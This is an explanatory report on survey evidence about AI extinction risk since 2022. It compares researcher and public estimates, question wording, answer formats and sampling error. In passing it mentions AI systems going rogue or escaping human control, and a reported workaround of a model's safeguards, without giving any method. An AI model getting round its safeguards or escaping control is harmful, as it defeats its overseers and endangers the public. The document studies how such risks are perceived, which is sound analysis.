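# How expert and public judgments of AI catastrophe risk have changed since 2022

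## The events since 2022 and the groups whose views were measured

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022, survey teams have repeatedly asked AI researchers, forecasters and the public whether AI could cause a global disaster and how likely that is. Forecasting surveys usually ask about a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask about a worse, extinction-level outcome, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

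*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares surveys of AI researchers from the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. Both asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey team's term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Their typical estimate of the chance of an extinction-level outcome was 5% in both surveys, even though an earlier arrival would leave less time to make the technology safe. Public worry, meanwhile, rose, fell back and rose again.

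Both groups already had some concern about AI before ChatGPT was released. Researchers' forecast for HLMI barely changed in the six years before the release (2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 one), and the 5% figure also predates ChatGPT. In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, a little over a third of American adults said AI's growing role in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while a larger share felt both about equally.

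### The groups and the terms

AI researchers, in these surveys, are people who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals, and most do not work on safety. In 2023, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had recently published in one of six top venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. They know the technology, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents have no known special skill at forecasting.

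Safety specialists are the much smaller group whose job is to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Many of them probably took up the work because they already thought the danger was large, so a high estimate from this group partly reflects who joins it.

Superforecasters are generalists whom forecasting researchers picked for their accuracy on short-range questions, such as an election or a price months away. Nobody can tell yet whether this skill carries over to questions about 2100. Pollsters measure the public's views, mostly by asking people how worried they are rather than asking for a probability.

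"Experts" can mean any mixture of these people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has questioned the same groups repeatedly since mid-2025, counts economists and policy specialists as experts, as well as computer scientists. Its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, give separate figures for experts, superforecasters and the public in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Newspapers often don't separate the groups, and a headline about experts growing more afraid may be based on conference authors in one year and safety specialists in the next. Conference authors also disagree widely among themselves. In the 2023 survey, more than a third of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, while half gave 5% or less.

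Because of that spread, it matters which average a survey team reports. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. The mean is the ordinary average, and a minority of very high answers can raise it substantially. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about AI advances causing an extinction-level outcome, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and a reporter could accurately quote either.

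A conditional estimate is the probability someone gives to an event assuming that something else happens, such as HLMI being developed. Suppose a researcher gives disaster a 10% chance if HLMI arrives, and gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving this century. The unconditional risk of disaster by that route is then 5%.

A wave is one round of a survey that the same team repeats over time. LEAP's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Two days after it closed, the US government forced one of the leading AI companies to switch off its best models, so the responses don't reflect that event.

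### ChatGPT and the two statements of 2023

ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022. It gained its first million users within days, according to Pedersen (2024) in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free research preview to collect feedback. The underlying model came from a series that had finished training in early 2022, before that summer's survey of researchers, so the launch mainly made existing technology visible to more people.

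GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. Within about two weeks, people were campaigning publicly to stop anyone from training a stronger one.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the open letter usually called the pause letter. It is dated 22 March 2023 but became public a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check.

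The Future of Life Institute's open letter objected to an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. It listed dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace people, but it did not use the word "extinction". Within days, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the letter did not call for an end to AI research and that products already on the market could stay there.

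Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, signed the open letter on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* from Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk also signed. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories on 29 March. On 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported more than 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000. The larger figure probably included names that the Future of Life Institute had yet to check. The institute's website now shows 31,810.

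Some of the sharpest objections came from people whose research the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they replied that the harms of AI were already here and came from the people and companies deploying it. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had drowned them out (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, 2023). Mitchell also told Reuters that nobody could say what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, which is a practical problem for a moratorium on systems above that threshold.

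Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case more systematically in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). They agreed that misinformation, lost work and safety were three of the main risks, but argued that the letter's drafters had chosen a speculative form of each over the one already hurting people. For example, they said the drafters had focused on deliberate disinformation campaigns rather than on users who trust a chatbot's wrong medical answer. They also thought it was hopeless to try to contain a technology that was so cheap to copy.

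Andrew Ng, another prominent deep-learning researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea," Fortune reported. He pointed to useful applications in health care and education, and said that only governments could enforce a pause and that their doing so would set a bad precedent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, wrote in TIME that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little.

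Very little of this argument was about probabilities. Mitchell and Yudkowsky both chose not to sign the letter, for very different reasons. A count of signatures is a poor substitute for a survey because it leaves out everyone who saw the letter and declined to sign, and it groups people who feared propaganda with those who feared the end of civilisation.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a narrower, one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It made no demands. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) explains that it was kept short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and brevity would help them see how many others shared that concern.

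This time the heads of the leading companies signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Meta's leaders did not sign. On the day of release, Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals besides the best-known names. The signatories also included philosophers, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia, so, like those of the pause letter, they were not a sample of AI researchers. Signing did not require chief executives to stop any work, which may partly explain why so many signed.

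Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan answered the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that the year's advances had perhaps raised the chance of an AI system going rogue and wiping out humanity, but denied that this made the risk a global priority. They argued that people misusing AI would do comparable harm sooner, and that the executives on the list were best placed to use the technology to gather power.

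Lazar and colleagues argued that anyone who thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone ought to shut down the data centres at once. The signatories were not doing so, and Lazar and colleagues inferred that most of them thought runaway AI was still some way off. That inference may be wrong, because an executive might expect a rival to carry on regardless. But Lazar and colleagues did separate how likely an outcome is from how urgently anyone should act on it, and surveys also measure these separately.

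Other researchers doubted the premise. A week later, in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), Ng wrote that he respected many of the scientists who had signed but wanted a conversation about realistic risks. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), published in Noema, a group of academics that included members of Bengio's institute, Mila, objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence.

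### From 2024 to 2026

No statement as well known followed in 2024, but the models kept improving. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers and did far better than its predecessors at mathematics and programming. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance with R1, a model anyone could download. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In 2024 and 2025 companies also began to sell agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

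On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because of concerns about hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and one that had been in the security-focused system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic gave eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others access so that they could repair their software first.

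Anthropic later released a model called Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against such use. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the workaround minor and did not think it justified a recall.

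Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The government did not publish the letter at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, so the account of its grounds comes mainly from Anthropic, which received it. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

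Employees of the AI companies appealed to the US government next. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The next day, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC11, 2026) reported a stronger request, that the government slow AI development.

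In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported his warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. *Why AI's own builders are suddenly begging you to slow down* (The News International, 2026) said his resignation set off a wave of warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

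Hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted about wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and about not being sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described a similar mood at the company that week. These people, some of them senior, chose to speak, and nobody had polled their colleagues on the same question.

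On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to work on security and alignment (getting the model to do what its makers intend). The pause letter had asked every laboratory to pause for six months. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

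## What the surveys ask and which answers can be compared

Pollsters ran surveys around most of these events, but their questions differed. Some asked people how worried they were about an AI disaster, others asked how likely one was, and a few asked how AI ranked beside other dangers. The same person may think an AI disaster is unlikely, worry about it anyway, and never think of AI when voting.

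The best-known question about how worried people are comes from the polling company YouGov. On 3 April 2023, days after the pause letter became public, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat).

In a likelihood question, respondents say how likely an outcome is, in words or as a number. For example, the median answer from AI researchers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) was 5%.

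Salience means how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on, and for AI catastrophe it is the hardest of the three to find data on. The closest measures rank AI against other possible causes of human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked Americans and Dutch people to name in their own words the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation that runs its own polls, thinks free answers may better capture what is already on people's minds, because respondents can't choose a danger from a list they first saw in the survey. But even a high rank among extinction risks wouldn't show whether voters care more about AI than about rents. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the polling,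 found it generally unclear how people weigh worries about AI against their other concerns.

### Shares of people and probabilities

The share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race reached 43% in 2025. The gap between that figure and the researchers' 5% doesn't measure how much more afraid the public is, because 43% is a share of people and 5% is a probability.

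YouGov reports the share of Americans who are concerned about extinction from AI, which doesn't show how likely they think it is. If every American put the chance at 5%, and 43% of them found that worrying, YouGov would report 43% concerned and the public's estimate would match the median researcher's. YouGov might also report 43% if the public's typical estimate were 0.1% or 30%.

The share of researchers who put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or more could be compared with the share of the public who do the same, but YouGov's question doesn't give the public share because it measured concern rather than probability. YouGov also asked only about the end of the human race, which is narrower than an extinction-level outcome.

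### What a "concerned" answer means

People can reasonably interpret YouGov's question in at least two ways. One respondent might say "very concerned" because the end of humanity would be terrible, while another might think it would be just as terrible but say "not very concerned" because they think it is very unlikely. The two may agree about the risk and differ only in how they interpret the question. Rethink Priorities pointed this out in 2023 and added that some people may instead report how anxious they feel. Dreksler and colleagues note that concern questions usually also leave open whether people should answer for themselves or for society.

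A second YouGov poll, of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April 2023, asked how likely each of nine possible causes was to end humanity and how concerned people were about it. The two answers did not always match. For AI they were close, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% concerned about it, but for an act of God the figures were 62% and 42%. Concern also varied more with age than perceived likelihood did. Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about human extinction from any cause, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over.

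Early in the YouGov poll, before any causes were listed, 43% of respondents said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% said they were concerned about AI causing it, and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. Concern about extinction in general ought to be at least as high as concern about any one cause. YouGov calls this inconsistency a conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more convincing than the general claim that contains it. Naming a cause seems to raise the number of people who say they are worried about it. This probably helps explain why 46% were concerned about AI when YouGov brought it up, while only about 7% of Americans named it unprompted.

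The order of the questions mattered much less. In the first April poll, YouGov asked about a pause in AI development before it asked about concern, and it quoted the pause letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism on social media, it moved the pause question later in the second poll, and the concern figure was again 46%. The figure is therefore fairly stable, and it can be used to track change over time as long as people keep interpreting the question in roughly the same mix of ways.

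Rethink Priorities tried to distinguish these meanings in a poll of 2,444 American adults that April. It asked separately how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 and within 50 years, and how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. The results look very different from YouGov's.

| What Americans answered in April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race | YouGov | 46% |
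| AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race (no time limit) | YouGov | 44% |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| Worry at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects | Rethink Priorities | 28% |
| AI the single likeliest cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

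Some of the gap between 44% and 22% must come from the time limit. Someone who thinks machines will replace humanity in the year 3000 could say yes to YouGov and no to Rethink Priorities. The size of that effect is hard to estimate because the two pollsters also used different samples and different answer scales ("somewhat likely" versus "moderately likely"). The difference between 9% and 22% is clearer evidence that the time limit matters, because the same people used the same scale and the figure more than doubled with a longer horizon.

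More surprisingly, only 28% worried a fair amount or more about AI's negative effects on life and society, while 46% had told YouGov they were concerned about extinction, which is only one of those effects. Many of the 46% were probably judging how bad extinction would be, or how seriously someone should take it, rather than describing something they regularly worried about. Daily worry was also more closely tied to expecting AI to be harmful overall than to expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests this may be because losing a job is easier to imagine.

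### How the answer format changes a probability

Asking for a number removes the ambiguity in "concerned" but creates a different problem, which the Forecasting Research Institute encountered during the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Experts and superforecasters in the tournament estimated global risks between June and October 2022. Alongside it, the institute surveyed 912 members of the public. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's results with the institute, they were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, so they did not represent the population of either country.

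Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the surveys to Rodriguez and Harris in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The first survey asked for percentages, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a second survey of the same group, the institute first showed people ten events with known odds, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through death by lightning (1 in 300,000), to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for extinction from any cause had fallen by a factor of 750,000.

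The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though both may have. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", and that percentages are awkward below 1% because they need decimals. That research is about how people read risks, not how they estimate them, but it is consistent with an effect of format. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may answer 1% or 2% on a percentage scale, but find "1 in 50" alarming and choose a larger X when answering "1 in X".

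The examples also gave people figures to pick from. When the institute later removed the lowest one, several respondents chose the lowest figure still on the list. Karger wasn't sure whether these people were very bad at judging small chances or were only trying to say that the risk was very low.

The second set of answers is not obviously better than the first. A 1 in 30 million chance of extinction from AI is a third of the chance that a random baby grows up to be president, which is an extremely confident forecast about the rest of the century. Most of these people probably had no precise number in mind, only a rough sense that extinction was unlikely, and they chose an answer that looked unlikely on the scale they were given.

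This problem also affects people who weren't recruited online. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a New York Times podcast for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. She wanted to be optimistic and said maybe 15%.

So the level of a public probability estimate deserves very little weight, and a match with an expert figure deserves little more. On the percentage scale, the public's 5% for extinction from any cause was between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%, but the public's estimate dropped sharply in the second survey. The relative size of the risks was more stable. AI's median was 40% of the any-cause median in the first survey and half of it in the second. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that people have firmer views on which dangers are bigger than on how big any of them is.

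It is unclear whether experts' estimates would fall in the same way, and this is an important gap. As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement of the results, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but the public's shift was so large that a much smaller one would still matter. A drop by a factor of 750, a thousandth of the public's, would turn 5% into less than 0.01%.

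Wording can affect answers much less when a question doesn't ask for a number. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it gave the letter's case for a pause, and 60% when it gave both sides. People seem to have a much clearer idea of whether they support a pause than of whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

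### Real changes and apparent ones

Even two polls with identical wording will differ a little because they reach different people. In March 2025, 37% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and later that year 43% did. Each poll had about 1,100 respondents.

The standard error measures how far a result typically strays by chance. For a share p in a random sample of n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives about 1.4 points for the 37% and 1.5 for the 43%. The standard error of the change is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.1 points. A six-point rise is nearly three times that, and chance alone would produce a change that large less than once in 200 times. It would produce a three-point change about one time in seven.

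Those odds are a bit too generous, because weighting makes poll results noisier. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the country. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the results sheet for the March poll, gives a margin of error of ±4 points, compared with about ±3 for a simple random sample of that size. If the later poll was similar, the standard error of the change is closer to 3 points than 2. The six-point rise is then about two standard errors, so it is still probably real, but a three-point change could easily be noise.

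A bigger sample reduces this kind of error but not the effect of wording, which can create a much larger apparent change. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. That month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered another poll, in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Quinnipiac's 73% is 30 points higher than YouGov's 43% from little more than a year earlier. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives 2026 figures of 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, both well below 73%. At least part of the 30-point difference is probably due to wording, since Quinnipiac asked about a threat to human survival, which is milder than the end of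 the human race that YouGov asked about.

*Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (Our World in Data, 2026) points out that long series with fixed wording are rare. Most AI surveys capture opinion at only one point in time. Surveys that put the same questions to experts and the public are rarer still, though Dreksler and colleagues describe one from October 2023, with 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers. Answers can therefore be compared over time only within the same series, and between groups only where both answered the same question, which rules out many headline comparisons.

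## AI researchers' estimates before and after ChatGPT

ESPAI is the main survey of AI researchers that used the same questions before and after ChatGPT. It is the source of the 2060 and 2047 dates and the 5% figure. Katja Grace leads the survey at AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### How the survey works

The 2022 wave ran from 12 June to 3 August, ending about four months before ChatGPT's release. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They shared the address list with another survey, so they contacted a random half of it, and 738 people (17%) responded.

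The 2023 wave ran from 5 to 24 October, after GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. It covered six venues instead of two, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team had working email addresses for 18,459 authors, offered each $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and got 2,778 responses.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned most respondents a subset of the questions, and often gave different people one of two or three wordings of the same question. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existing to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Everyone had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers,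 averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average curve reached 50%.

Estimates depended heavily on which of these two formats respondents used. In 2023, people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. That gap is wider than the 13-year change between the waves. The change still looks real, because both waves split respondents evenly between the formats, and even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

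ESPAI measures risk in two ways. In one question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Some respondents in 2022 and nearly all in 2023 also got a direct question about the probability of an extinction-level outcome. Different versions of this question covered AI advances in general, humans losing control of AI systems, and, from 2023, AI advances within the next 100 years.

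### What changed between 2022 and 2023

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI: median | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI: mean | 14% | 9% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI: share giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
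| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances: median (mean) | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Extinction-level outcome from losing control of AI: median (mean) | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances within 100 years: median (mean) | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

Among people who gave years rather than probabilities, Grace and colleagues estimate that the date by which they thought HLMI was 50% likely moved about 12 years earlier, give or take roughly five years. Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Both waves asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and the average forecast moved one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later.

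The risk estimates are harder to interpret. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016, but the mean fell by five percentage points and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell by ten. The drop in that share is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The steady median can hide changes in researchers' estimates. Most people answer in round numbers, so probably few researchers chose anything between 5% and 10%. In that case, the median stays at 5% as long as more than half of them give at least 5% and fewer than half give at least 10%. In 2022, 48% gave at least 10%, so a shift of two or three percentage points would have raised the median to 10% or close to it. In 2023, only 38% did, and the median was still 5%. The direct questions also show how a small difference in answers can change the median.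 In 2023, 47% gave at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome from AI advances, and the median was 5%. For losing control of AI, the share was only four points higher, at 51%, but the median was twice as high, at 10%.

Those two answers are also inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to an extinction-level outcome, so it can't be the more probable of the two, yet researchers gave it the higher mean in both waves. YouGov's respondents were inconsistent in a similar way, so naming a cause seems to affect specialists' estimates too.

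Neither of the direct questions with a 2022 baseline shows the fall. The 2022 groups were small (149 and 162 people), so neither question alone can rule out a modest change. Pooling the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a change in the mean of about −0.2 points with a standard error of 1.5, so a real fall of five points would probably have shown up.

The switch from two venues to six might explain why only the "extremely bad" question moved. Grace and colleagues report that researchers from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample, but their appendix compares only forecast dates, not answers to the risk questions. Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence differed by a quarter of a year between the original and added venues, so the new venues can't account for the 13-year shift in that forecast.

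About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the original conferences. If their mean had stayed at 14%, everyone else would have had to average about 2% to bring the whole sample down to 9%. A gap that wide seems unlikely between groups that agree so closely about dates. The new venues could more easily explain the smaller share giving at least 10%, since that would need 24% of the newcomers against 48% of the rest, though that is still a large difference.

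The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. In 2022, only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the "extremely bad" question. If unworried people were more likely to quit, the 2022 figures were too high, but the mean would still have been between 10% and 11% even if every missing respondent had answered 0%. The order of the questions also changed somewhat between the two waves, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the effect of that change is unknown.

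The fall is probably at least partly real, though it appears on only one form of the question and could be smaller than five points. The mean for "extremely good" outcomes also dropped slightly, which means that researchers moved some of their probability from both ends to the middle rather than becoming more optimistic. ESPAI does not show any clear rise in researchers' estimates during the year of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two public statements.

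Their other expectations about what would follow HLMI were just as steady. In all three published waves, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. The median researcher also gave a 10% chance each time that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' estimates of when HLMI will arrive but hardly affected their views about its consequences.

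Support for safety research grew mostly before ChatGPT. The share of researchers who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and then to 70% in 2023. In 2022, 59% of researchers thought that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 55% in 2023.

### How a nearer date can raise the risk

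The 13-year change in the expected date of HLMI is consistent with the unchanged 5% estimate because researchers answered the "extremely bad" question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, regardless of when. A researcher who used to expect HLMI in 2060 and now expects it in 2047 has no reason to give a different percentage, unless they also think that HLMI will be more dangerous if it comes sooner.

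The risk within a given period is the conditional estimate multiplied by the chance that HLMI arrives in that period, so it depends on when HLMI is expected. Grace and colleagues give the years by which HLMI has a 10% and a 50% chance of arriving, but not the chance that it arrives by 2050. A smooth curve through those two points puts that chance at roughly 40% in the 2022 wave and 55% in the 2023 wave. Both percentages, and anything calculated from them, are illustrative.

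| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2050 (illustrative) | 40% | 55% |
| Risk using the median conditional estimate (5%, then 5%) | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Risk using the mean conditional estimate (14%, then 9%) | 5.6% | 5.0% |

The risk rises by more than a third if calculated from the median conditional estimate, which did not change, but falls slightly if calculated from the mean, which fell by 36%. The nearer date raises the chance of HLMI by 2050 by a factor of 1.375, so the conditional estimate would have to fall by about 27% to offset it. If changes in the sample and the questions caused some of the fall in the mean, the true fall may have been too small to offset the effect of the date.

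The result also depends on which date is used. Other ESPAI respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which sounds nearly the same as HLMI. They gave much later dates, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. The chance of this by 2050 was 10% in the 2022 wave and, using the same kind of curve, about 18% in the 2023 wave. With these figures, the risk rises from 0.5% to 0.9% using the median and from 1.4% to 1.6% using the mean.

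The calculation treats HLMI as equally dangerous whenever it arrives, which someone who thinks safety research needs time would not accept. It also multiplies one group average by another, which gives too low an answer if the people who expect HLMI soonest are also the most worried. The data give slight evidence of this. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and their median on the direct extinction questions was 10%, against 5% for those who took it in Europe or North America. The result is the risk from HLMI that arrives by 2050, but the disaster itself could come later, because the survey questions are about the long run.

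The date matters less over a longer period, because if HLMI is nearly certain to arrive eventually, bringing it forward by 13 years hardly changes the total risk. Answers to the direct questions without a time limit were therefore unlikely to reflect the change in dates. Answers to the version limited to the next 100 years could have reflected some of it, but the team first asked that version in 2023.

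### Criticisms of the survey

Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, which would push the estimates up. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the extinction question had all been the least worried people in the sample.

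To check for bias from people who never started the survey, Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and compared them. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Neither group's answers differed much from the rest. Researchers in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and since those educated there gave higher estimates of extinction risk, a balanced sample might have produced slightly higher estimates overall.

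People with a long-standing worry about AI can't be the reason the survey's median probability for an extinction-level outcome is 5%. Grace's best evidence for this comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", which meant at most that it had come up in conversation a few times, the median was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents had given it "a great deal" of thought.

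People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can give very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range among audience members who answered a question adapted from ESPAI before a public event at Harvard University. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Still, the difference in respondents probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 50%.

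The argument from people who had hardly thought about the question is convincing for the median but weaker for the mean, because respondents who had thought more about it gave higher answers (a median of 9%). If they were overrepresented, the mean is too high. Relying on people who had barely considered the question is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the 5% as a forecast. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Their 5% may be sincere but close to a guess.

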